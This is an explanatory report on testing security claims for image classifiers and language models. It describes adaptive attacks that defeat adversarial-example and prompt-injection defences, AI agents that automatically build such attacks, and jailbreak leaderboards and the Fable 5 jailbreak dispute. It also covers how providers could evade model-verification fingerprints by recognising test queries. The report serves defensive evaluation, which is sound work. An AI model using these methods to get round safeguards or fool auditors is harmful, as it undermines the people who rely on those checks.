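An adaptive attack is designed around how a particular defence works. Almost no designers tested their defences this way in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all thirteen defences they examined from leading conferences, although most of the designers had tried adaptive attacks. Often the designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the designers' own.

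Xiao's defence, *k-winners-take-all*, shows what an adaptive attack can add to AutoAttack. In each layer, it keeps the *k* largest values and sets the others to zero. If a layer produces 0.50, 0.49 and 0.10 and *k* is 1, only the 0.50 survives. Lowering that value by 0.02 makes the 0.49 survive instead, so the next layer receives quite different input. As the designers intended, the loss therefore jumps up and down as the image changes, and the gradient at any one point gives almost no information about the loss a short distance away.

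Tramèr and colleagues began with ordinary projected gradient descent, using 400 steps instead of the designers' 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image to smooth out the fluctuations and find the overall slope. Taking 100 steps with these averaged gradients reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with this defence from the reported 50.0% to 0.16%. AutoAttack had reduced a similar network's accuracy to 18.50%. Adversarial training alone would have kept accuracy far above either figure, so adding the defence had made the network less robust.

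Another of the thirteen, *The Odds are Odd*, tries to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to an image and rejecting the image if the classifier's scores shift too much. The paper reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Projected gradient descent is easy to catch this way because it makes the classifier extremely confident in the wrong label, and that confidence drops when noise is added. The method can also catch attacks that look for the smallest possible change, because they stop right at the boundary between two labels, where noise easily flips the answer.

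An attacker can avoid both by imitating an ordinary image. Tramèr and colleagues picked an unaltered image *x*ₜ from another class and searched for an allowed change that minimised

‖*z*(*x*′) − *z*(*x*ₜ)‖²,

where *z* is the classifier's list of scores. The altered image then has roughly the scores of a normal picture of something else. It always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught it 17% of the time, or 10% in a more elaborate version with ten kinds of noise. Averaging the objective over the noise as well reduced detection to 0%, below the detector's rate of false alarms on unaltered images.

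The designers had already tried averaging over the noise, but with the usual objective of making the classifier as wrong as possible. A better search could not have helped, because the images that best met this objective were exactly the overconfident ones that the detector is designed to flag. Tramèr and colleagues recommend a *consistent* loss, one where a higher value always means a more successful attack on the whole defence, including any detector.

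Defences still do worse against adaptive attacks than against standard ones. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that read web pages as images. With JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did. For language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes adaptive attacks that fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences.

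### Checking whether the attack was strong enough

A verifier can often tell from a developer's own figures that an attack was too weak. Three relationships should hold for any classifier, and Athalye and colleagues list a violation of any of them among the signs of obfuscated gradients.

**More steps should never make an attack less successful**, provided it keeps its best result so far. If accuracy is still falling when the attack stops, the reported figure is too high. The figure may be too high even if accuracy has levelled off, because an attack can stop improving before it finds the worst image. When Croce and Hein ran projected gradient descent for 1,000 steps with various fixed step sizes, the loss tended to level off below what APGD reached.

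**Accuracy should fall to zero as ε grows.** With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square. A classifier that gives the square a fixed label is correct on about one image in ten on a ten-class test. At ε = 1, the attacker can substitute any picture. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the designers of one defence for handwritten digits had attacked it at ε = 0.5 without bringing accuracy to zero.

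**White-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box attacks.** On Xiao's model, the black-box Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, while the best gradient attack reduced it only to 32.34%, so the gradients were misleading.

A model that fails the last check may still be robust. Square Attack also beat every gradient attack on eight of the nine digit classifiers that Croce and Hein tested, usually by a few points. One of those eight has a certified accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack. Its worst-case accuracy lies between those two figures, so the defence works. The failed check showed only that the gradient attacks missed some adversarial inputs. After a failed check, a verifier should run stronger attacks before drawing any conclusion about the model.

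Comparing attacks designed for different distances can also help reveal weak ones. The k-winners-take-all paper included attacks that minimise ℓ2 distance but scored them by ℓ∞ distance. These should do much worse than attacks designed for ℓ∞, yet the results were often within a few points, which suggests that the ℓ∞ attacks were weak.

None of this helps if the developer has published too little. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning signs in the evaluation of *The Odds are Odd*, partly because it gave few figures beyond the detection rates. A verifier should therefore ask for accuracy at several values of ε and several step counts or, better, run those tests directly.

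### AI agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, since no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. An AI agent might still automate them by reading each defence's code and writing a new attack for it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* on 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course.

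The agent received a defence's source code, 1,000 images and a value of ε, and had to produce altered images. An attack succeeded if it reduced accuracy to less than half its value on the unaltered images. The agent worked through four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model in that test, and the table shows for how many of the 51 published defences it completed each stage.

| Stage | Defences completed |
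|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier correctly | 31 |
| Compute a gradient through it | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a many-step attack work | 11 |

Most of the agents' failures came from software trouble. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the agent could take steps but never worked out how to fix the gradients. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 of the 24 simplified defences and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18, although the older model broke only six of the published ones.

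Performance improved quickly. The version of *AutoAdvExBench* presented at a conference in July 2025 reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences, and that several agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the simplified ones. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now. The figures also shouldn't be judged against 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues' best classifier, for example, keeps more than three quarters of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, so it can't count as broken unless someone finds a far better attack.

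Language models provide stronger evidence. In *Claudini* (2026), agents such as Claude Code received a library of more than 30 published attack methods and a script that scored new ones within a fixed computing budget. The agents repeatedly proposed, tested and revised methods, and the resulting algorithms outperformed all the published ones. *Claudini* reports a success rate of up to 80% for the best of them against an open-weight safety filter from OpenAI, compared with less than 50% for existing methods. Agents without the library did significantly worse, so human research still supplied many of the starting ideas.

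A verifier can now have an agent attempt an adaptive attack cheaply. In the earlier *AutoAdvExBench* tests, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. If the attack succeeds on an image, it proves that the defence fails on that image. A failed attempt may only mean that the agent couldn't get the code to run, so the verifier should read the log to see where the agent stopped. Human experts have the same problem. Carlini and colleagues started with 211 papers on defences with published code and, after a few hours' work on each, could reproduce only 46. A developer who wants a claim tested should supply a working copy of the whole defence.

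### The canary audit

To find a classifier's weakest inputs, Jung and Szyller planted mislabelled images, which they call *canaries*, in its training set. Their main experiment, on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, went as follows:

1. Train a reference classifier on the ordinary data.
2. For each training image, take the reference classifier's *margin*, which is the right label's score minus the runner-up's. Subtract ε times the sum of the absolute values of the margin's gradient. This estimates how low an attacker could push the margin if the classifier were linear.
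3. Choose the 500 images with the lowest results, 1% of the training set, and replace each one's label with the runner-up.
4. Adversarially train a new classifier on the altered data.
5. Take each canary to which the new classifier gives the planted label, and use projected gradient descent to look for an allowed change that brings the true label back.

For example, in step 2, an image with a margin of 2 and a gradient sum of 100 gets 2 − (8/255 × 100) ≈ −1.1, which marks it as fragile. An image with a margin of 5 and a gradient sum of 50 gets about 3.4.

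The new classifier learned the planted label for 337 of the 500 canaries. Of those, 307 (91.10%) reverted to the true label, compared with a success rate of 36.82% for an ordinary attack. Jung and Szyller conclude that standard tests miss systematic weaknesses.

The comparison is less damaging than it seems, because the two percentages measure opposite things. Suppose a canary is a picture of a cat that the researchers labelled "dog". The trained classifier calls it a dog, then calls it a cat after a change too small to notice. The answer is unstable, but the second answer is correct, and a user would be worse off if the classifier kept answering "dog". The ordinary attack turns right answers into wrong ones. The 91.10% therefore can't be used to estimate the share of correctly classified images that an attacker could exploit, even among images near a boundary.

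Jung and Szyller ran a control experiment that supports this reading. They matched each canary with an ordinary training image of the same class and a similar score in step 2, and left that image's label unchanged. The classifier still gave the runner-up label to 119 of these 500 images. The same attack returned 118 of the 119 to their true label, with smaller changes on average than the canaries needed (2.82/255 compared with 3.87/255). Planting wrong labels therefore made the mistakes more common, but not easier to reverse. Most of the fragility comes from choosing images near a boundary and looking only at the ones the classifier gets wrong.

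Training on the canaries more often also made the classifier look more robust on them by the audit's measure, although it had memorised more of their wrong labels. In a separate set of runs, showing the classifier ten copies of each canary instead of one raised the share it learned from 25.0% to 60.2%, while the share of learned canaries that reverted fell from 65.60% to 35.88%.

The audit also examines a different model from the one the developer delivers, because someone has to plant the canaries before training. The classifier retrained with canaries had 81.16% clean accuracy and 51.31% robust accuracy, compared with 84.22% and 49.43% for the one trained without them. Across three training runs with different random seeds, between 88.45% and 91.10% of learned canaries reverted. These results are reasonable evidence about the training method, but not about a delivered model that the developer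 trained differently or altered afterwards.

Jung and Szyller repeated the audit on two kinds of certified classifier, one using randomized smoothing and the other trained with interval and CROWN bounds. About 27% and 32% of the learned canaries reverted within the full limits of the tests, but none did so inside its own certified radius. Sound certificates would produce this result, but it doesn't prove that they are sound, since a 20-step attack could miss a violation.

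The scoring in step 2 may be the most useful part of the audit for a verifier, and it doesn't require retraining. A verifier with the delivered weights can score test images that the classifier labels correctly, attack the most fragile ones and record the smallest change that fools the classifier on each. Scoring 50,000 images took Jung and Szyller 26 seconds. The results would apply to the delivered model and would count only changes from right answers to wrong ones.

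### What each level of access allows

The tests a verifier can run depend on what the developer hands over.

| Access | Tests it allows | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Adversarial examples copied from a substitute model; attacks that use only the final label | Copied examples usually fail on more than half of images |
| Scores for every label | Square Attack; gradients estimated from many small changes | Needs millions of queries and can badly overstate robustness |
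| Weights and working code | All of AutoAttack; adaptive attacks; certifiers | The adaptive attack has to be built for each defence |
| Training data, training code and computing power as well | Retraining; the canary audit | Tests the training method, not the delivered weights |

Many verifiers who can see only a classifier's output labels would train a substitute model and try its adversarial examples on the real classifier. Tramèr and colleagues warn that even the best attacks of this kind typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less. Attacks that query the real classifier and use the labels it returns to adjust their inputs can do as well as gradient attacks, but only if they run long enough.

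Scores make the search much easier. Square Attack takes up to 5,000 queries per image, or five million for a test of 1,000 images, and a developer could refuse or slow down that many queries. For the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in Croce and Hein's comparison at 8/255, Square Attack alone gave a robust accuracy 7 to 10 points higher than the full suite did. A verifier can't correct for this error by subtracting a fixed amount, because it is sometimes much larger. Chan's model had a robust accuracy of 71.43% under Square Attack, when the true figure was at most 0.26%.

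A verifier with the weights avoids that error, as long as the developer also supplies every other part of the defence, such as a detector or a step that compresses the image. Access to the training process adds less than the computation it requires might suggest. The canary audit needs two adversarial training runs, each of which took about 80 minutes on one processor for a small network and small pictures. The largest ImageNet models would need far more computation, and few verifiers would have the resources to run it.

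## Independent tests of deployed language models

Nobody can compute a certificate for a commercial language model and the filters around it, so outsiders have to test them with attacks. How much such a test reveals depends on how the tester chose the attacks and what the tester is allowed to publish.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In June and July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, ran the same attacks against four leading models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The team started from 67 techniques, such as role play, encodings and false claims of authority, most of them adapted from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced attacker put together 500 more.

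The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so each one went through up to three rounds for each model and domain:

1. Try it on eight requests, and continue if it works on at least four.
2. Try it on 24 others, and continue if it works on at least half.
3. Try it on all 72 requests in the domain, and count it as universal if it works on at least 75%.

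| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The first two costs are what FAR.AI spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. Timm and colleagues also modelled an attacker who screens candidates cheaply and then checks the promising ones thoroughly. That raised the estimates to between $102 and $206 for Grok, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini. The models ranked in the same order under every assumption they tried. Grok and Gemini were generally weak, but in biology random search found no universal jailbreak for any of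 the four models.

Models with the same score can have different defences. When the team sent the harmful requests to Fable 5 without a jailbreak, the service blocked every one before the model began to answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked most of the biological and cyber requests in this way, but no more than 20% in any other domain, where nearly all refusals came from the model itself. The zeros in the table are results for whole services, so they don't show how either model would behave if an attacker got past its filters.

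### What a count of zero can show

Suppose that a share *p* of all the possible combinations are universal jailbreaks for Fable 5. The chance that 1,000 independent random draws all miss them is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%.

With 95% confidence, no more than about 0.3% of the combinations are universal. That bound still allows up to 300,000 working jailbreaks among 100 million combinations, and an attacker who drew 10,000 combinations in the same way could expect up to 30 successes.

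The formula applies only if the tester draws every attempt in the same way, so it doesn't cover the 500 attempts the expert chose. Counting all 1,500 would wrongly lower the bound to 0.2% and the expected successes to 20. On the weaker models, the expert's combinations succeeded far more often than the random ones. For Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert also reused favourite techniques, so when one combination failed, similar ones were likely to fail as well, and 500 related attempts provide less information than 500 independent ones. The expert's failure against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is still good evidence that they are hard to break, perhaps better evidence than the random search, but it can't be turned into a percentage because nobody knows what the next expert would choose.

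The cost of "over $14,000" comes from the same kind of bound. At a success rate of 0.3%, an attacker needs 333 attempts on average. Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,000, but the calculation gives a minimum only for the average cost. At a 0.3% success rate, 26% of attackers would succeed within their first 100 attempts, for less than a third of the money. Even the full $14,000 would not deter a government or a well-funded criminal group.

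Members of FAR.AI's team checked the automated judge by labelling 600 replies by hand, and found that it had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If it made errors at the same rates in the main test, a jailbreak that worked on 75% of requests would score about 58% and would not count as universal. The totals for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low, and a zero means only that no combination reached 75% with this judge.

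The most important limit is that FAR.AI excluded adaptive attacks, which revise prompts based on the target's replies. All of its attacks, including the follow-up messages, were fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because running them for so many combinations would have been too expensive. The excluded methods include Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated technique that AISI announced in February 2026. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress, so the exclusion matters most for the two models that scored zero. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own summary, calls the result "not a certificate of safety".

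Failing the test is much more informative than passing it. Fixed combinations of mostly public techniques worked against Grok and Gemini but not against two competitors' services, so better defences were clearly available.

### Results before and after attackers adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* measures how much difference adaptation makes. Each of its attacks repeats a cycle of proposing prompts, scoring them against the defended system, and using the best to propose better ones. One version uses a language model to rewrite the prompts, and another updates the attacking model's weights after each round of scoring. The researchers also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants.

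The table gives attack success rates for 11 of the 12 defences. The tests differ between rows, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences. A dash means the source gives no figure in its text.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | as low as 1% | over 95% |
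| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injections | 2% | 96% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore injections | – | 100% |
| Circuit breakers | Reroutes harmful internal states | – | 100% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised warning to the prompt | – | 98% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter for injections | – | over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters for injections | – | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | – | 76% to 95% |

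The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, gives a model a secret test task and checks whether the input keeps the model from completing it. Its designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the new attack got past it every time.

Attackers succeeded more often against the MELON defence when they knew its design. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions in both runs. An automated attacker that knew nothing about this check succeeded 76% of the time, because some injections happened to work in only one of the runs. An attacker that had read the MELON paper deliberately tried to create such injections and succeeded 95% of the time.

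On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the contest participants together succeeded in all of them. This shows that a verifier who runs only automated attacks will miss some that work. It doesn't show that a typical person beats the search, because it compares hundreds of people with one program.

These percentages don't carry over directly to Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers tested each defence separately, while commercial services combine several. They also gave the attacker unlimited attempts and, for the filters, access to the filter's confidence score. A company can withhold the score and close the accounts of people who keep trying. But most of the 12 defences had originally been reported to stop nearly every attack, as Fable 5 did in FAR.AI's test, and those reports were almost useless for predicting how the defences would perform against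 adaptive attacks. Until someone publishes a thorough adaptive test of the two leading services, their zeros are best read as evidence that they resist less determined attackers.

### The MLCommons benchmark

The industry consortium MLCommons tries to separate the effect of an attack from a model's ordinary behaviour. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight models with downloadable weights, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, and they call this difference of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap. For requests about violent crime, the share rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, so a model that reliably refuses a plain request may still comply when the request is rewritten.

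The attacks made three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, give unsafe replies less often. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell whether the models recognised the attacks, the models failed to understand the rewritten requests, or the judge failed to understand the replies. Only recognising the attacks would be a sign of robustness, and even then a model might be reacting to the style of known jailbreaks, which a new attack may not share.

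The judge is a bigger problem here than in FAR.AI's test. Compared with human labels, it passed 16.4% of unsafe replies as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe replies as unsafe. These rates can't apply to the whole benchmark. If they did, the judge would have flagged at least 37.9% of replies to the attacks, even if all of them had been safe, but it flagged only 18.65%. The hand-labelled replies must have been harder to judge than typical ones, so nobody can use the published error rates to correct the results. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as precise. They consider the judge stable enough to compare models, but say its errors may vary between models, which would distort the comparison.

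MLCommons keeps its attack prompts secret so that developers can't train on them, and shows the details only to approved reviewers. FAR.AI likewise shares its full report with governments, developers and established researchers on request. Secrecy keeps a test useful for longer, but readers without access can't repeat the test and have to trust the organisation that ran it.

### The Fable 5 dispute

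People can disagree about what even a successful attack shows. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with filters intended to block help with cyberattacks. It offered the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, as Mythos 5, only to selected organisations for defensive work. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one.

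According to Fortune (2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it on June 11 during a call with White House officials about another subject. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* adds that executives from other technology companies also raised concerns. On June 12, the US government used its export control powers to order Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

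According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had issued the order reluctantly after Amodei refused. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the order gave no details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would stop every leading developer from releasing new models.

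Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the government's response seemed far out of line with the findings, since the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* gives the case for intervening, which is that Anthropic itself had decided the model was too dangerous to release without its safeguards, so the public version might be dangerous too if outsiders could easily bypass them.

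Anthropic's best evidence came later, in its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). When the company gave the same tasks to other models, many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight it tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. This is strong evidence that the replies in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence that the technique was harmless, because results on easy vulnerabilities don't show what the technique would have obtained on hard ones, where Fable 5 is more capable than the other models.

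The dispute was hard to settle partly because the industry had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond existing tools?
- How many different harmful tasks does it work for?
- How little effort does it take to turn into an attack?
- How easily could someone else find it?

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two criteria. It might score high on the others, because Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. A scale like this would make the disagreement clearer, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh the scores, and a developer has a stake in that decision.

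### What the government's test could establish

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted its restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The 99% figure covers one known technique and doesn't measure how well the filter handles variations on it. If just under 1% of attempts got through and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have up to a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that the few replies that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

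Before the relaunch, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested the safeguards with and without a new filter. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". By running the same attacks on both versions, CAISI could find out whether the filter stopped Amazon's technique and whether it made any other attack easier. If CAISI had found a universal jailbreak, that would have disproved Anthropic's statement that nobody had yet found one.

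If CAISI looked for one and failed, its result, like FAR.AI's, covers only the attacks it tried and the effort it made. Anthropic's description doesn't give the attacks, the effort or a success rate. "Extraordinarily strong" doesn't specify a particular result, so no later experiment could contradict it. Readers also have the assessment only in Anthropic's words. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, but that approval doesn't measure how well the model resists attacks either.

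For an outsider, FAR.AI's test of Fable 5 two weeks later is better evidence, because it came with counts, a definition of success and known error rates. Both tests apply to the safeguards in place at the time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a later retraining of the biology filter to let through more harmless requests, so an outsider would have to test again to know whether the old results still hold.

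Strong filters can also make independent testing harder. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 when it came out, because the service refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. A tester who didn't notice the switch would have attributed Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

### Access and the right to publish

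When CAISI tested Fable 5, it was already losing its ability to report publicly. An executive order of June 2 set up voluntary government access to new models up to 30 days before release, but divided the testing among several security agencies instead of putting CAISI in charge. Officials then told CAISI to stop publishing its reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A letter of June 26 from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised the matter with two of the president's advisers. In November, an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), said the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

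The centre has a new name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its role as leading unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements with developers. The halt in publication is only partial, since NIST's list of the centre's work includes draft guidance on testing and an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June. But other researchers can test GLM-5.2 themselves because its weights are public, and they have no such alternative for Fable 5.

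Developers have meanwhile given some private evaluators internal access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would have access similar to that of employees. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations.

| Tester | Access | Publication |
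|---|---|---|
| CAISI, now CAISSI | Whatever developers agree to; Anthropic has promised early access to new models and their safeguards | The government decides |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Within a scope agreed for each | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
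| FAR.AI | The same interface as any paying customer | FAR.AI decides, and withholds details that would help attackers |

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. Even the best of these arrangements depends on the developer's consent, but they still help considerably in checking a hardening claim. Depending on the agreement, an evaluator with inside access could test a model with its filters switched off, see which layer stopped an attack, or use a filter's scores to build an adaptive attack. The right to publish matters just as much, because without it the public can't tell whether a model passed, failed, or was never tested.

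### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples and tampering with training data. The system's instructions for use must state its accuracy.

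Article 15 doesn't define an appropriate level, and leaves details such as ε, the list of attacks and the minimum robust accuracy to technical standards. For most kinds of high-risk system, developers may also assess their own compliance. A statement that a system complies with Article 15 is therefore a hardening claim that a verifier can test only if the developer also names the attacks and reports the results.

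The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties from August 2, 2026 to most high-risk systems, and from August 2, 2027 to those built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so anyone relying on the article should check the current text.

A general-purpose model such as Fable 5 doesn't fall under Article 15 of the EU AI Act merely because it is powerful. Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, but not to publish the results.

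## Checking that the model examined is the model in use

Every test and certificate described so far applies to a particular model. It is useful to the public only if the provider, the company that runs the model for its users, serves that same model with the same safeguards. This can fail in several ways:

- The provider answers some or all requests with a different model, perhaps because it costs less to run.
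- The developer or provider changes the model after the test, by fine-tuning it or by *quantising* it, which means storing its weights with fewer digits.
- The provider drops a filter that was running during the test, loosens its threshold or adds hidden instructions to every prompt.
- The provider recognises the tester's account or prompts and treats them differently from everyone else's.

Some of these changes are not meant to deceive. Developers routinely quantise models, and people sometimes deploy the wrong version by mistake. Whatever the reason for the change, the old test result no longer applies.

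*API-TAIL* (2026) is a method for detecting substitution when a provider diverts only a fraction of requests to a weaker model. If 10% are diverted, a tester who sends 20 prompts has a 12% chance of reaching only the advertised model. An attacker who wants the weaker model can repeat a jailbreak and has a 90% chance of reaching it within 22 attempts.

### Identifying a model by its replies

A verifier who compares the service's replies with those of a trusted copy has to allow for legitimate differences in settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the replies are. In tests for *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), an audit flagged a complete substitution 78% of the time and a small change to the genuine model's temperature 8% of the time. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools models call instead of the text they write, and distinguished all 630 pairs of model versions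 in its tests.

The comparison is much stronger if the provider cooperates. A language model picks each token partly at random, and those random choices depend on a starting number called the seed. In *DiFR* (2025), the provider and the verifier use the same seed, so a trusted copy of the model should choose nearly the same tokens. Comparing the tokens distinguished the original model from one quantised to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

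### Why a provider can recognise test queries

For image classifiers, researchers have tried to reduce the number of queries needed by designing *fingerprints*, inputs whose labels are especially likely to change if anyone alters the model. Many lie close to the boundary between several labels, where a slight change to the weights is enough to change the label. The verifier records the original model's labels for these inputs and checks whether the service still returns them.

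*The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) describes how a dishonest provider can defeat fingerprinting. The provider keeps a copy of the original model to answer any query that looks like a fingerprint, and answers all other queries with a modified model.

Sensitivity alone makes fingerprints recognisable. A provider could make its own altered version of the model, run each query through both that version and the original, and treat the query as a fingerprint if the labels differ. In the study, alterations changed the labels of 49.4% of the fingerprints from the most sensitive method and 7.1% of ordinary images, so this test would correctly classify 49.4% of those fingerprints and 92.9% of ordinary images, an average of 71.1%. In general, if the share of labels that change is higher for fingerprints than for ordinary inputs by Δ, the average is (1 + Δ)/2. The best possible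 detector does at least as well, so a fingerprint can be unrecognisable only if it is no more sensitive than an ordinary image.

Practical detectors do far better than this minimum. Hoque and colleagues trained one for each of five fingerprinting methods, mainly using numbers that the original model computes when it classifies an image. The table gives the average number of queries a verifier must send to see ten changed labels. The figures without a detector follow from the rates at which labels changed.

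| Test images | Flagged by the detector | Queries without a detector | Queries with a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBSF | 99.89% | 22 | 61,400 |
| SDBF | 100% | 20 | at least 450,000 |
| SSF | 99.78% | 77 | 96,400 |
| PublicCheck | 98.11% | 34 | 2,602 |
| MiSentry | 96.07% | 48 | 1,651 |
| Ordinary images | 1.20% | 141 | 143 |

Ordinary images work better than fingerprints against a provider that knows the method. For a 95% chance of seeing ten changes, 221 ordinary images are enough, compared with between 2,589 and more than 708,000 fingerprints. The provider can't answer ordinary images from the stored copy without giving its customers the original model's answers too.

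Testing with ordinary images can reveal an alteration only if it changes the model's answers to such images. If it changes one answer in 10,000, the verifier needs about 100,000 queries to see ten differences, and a backdoor that only a secret key opens may never show up. A provider could also recognise the tester from the account or the timing of the queries, which these detectors did not use.

The theorem explains only part of the detectors' success. SSF fingerprints are not much more sensitive than ordinary images, so the theorem guarantees an average of only 52.9%, yet the detector caught nearly all of them. It probably picked up traces of how the images were made, and a better method might leave fewer. Hoque and colleagues designed a method that lowered the share caught to 60.5%, but its fingerprints changed labels only 7.19% of the time, hardly more often than ordinary images. Fingerprints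 kept their advantage in one case, where the provider had trained its detector on the wrong method and the verifier needed 66 queries instead of 221.

### Committing to the weights

A developer can commit to the exact model it tested by publishing the test results with a *hash* of the weights, a value that changes if anyone alters a single bit. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that people who download an open model can check its hash, whereas users of a closed model can only send queries.

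A matching hash identifies a file, but doesn't show that the service used that file to produce a reply. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) addresses this with a scheme in which the provider commits to records of its computations, and an auditor then selects some to check. If 1% of the records are false, an auditor who reruns 300 at random has about a 5% chance of missing all the false ones. Users must also be able to confirm that their own replies are in the records, because the provider could otherwise keep accurate records of computations that weren't used to answer anyone.

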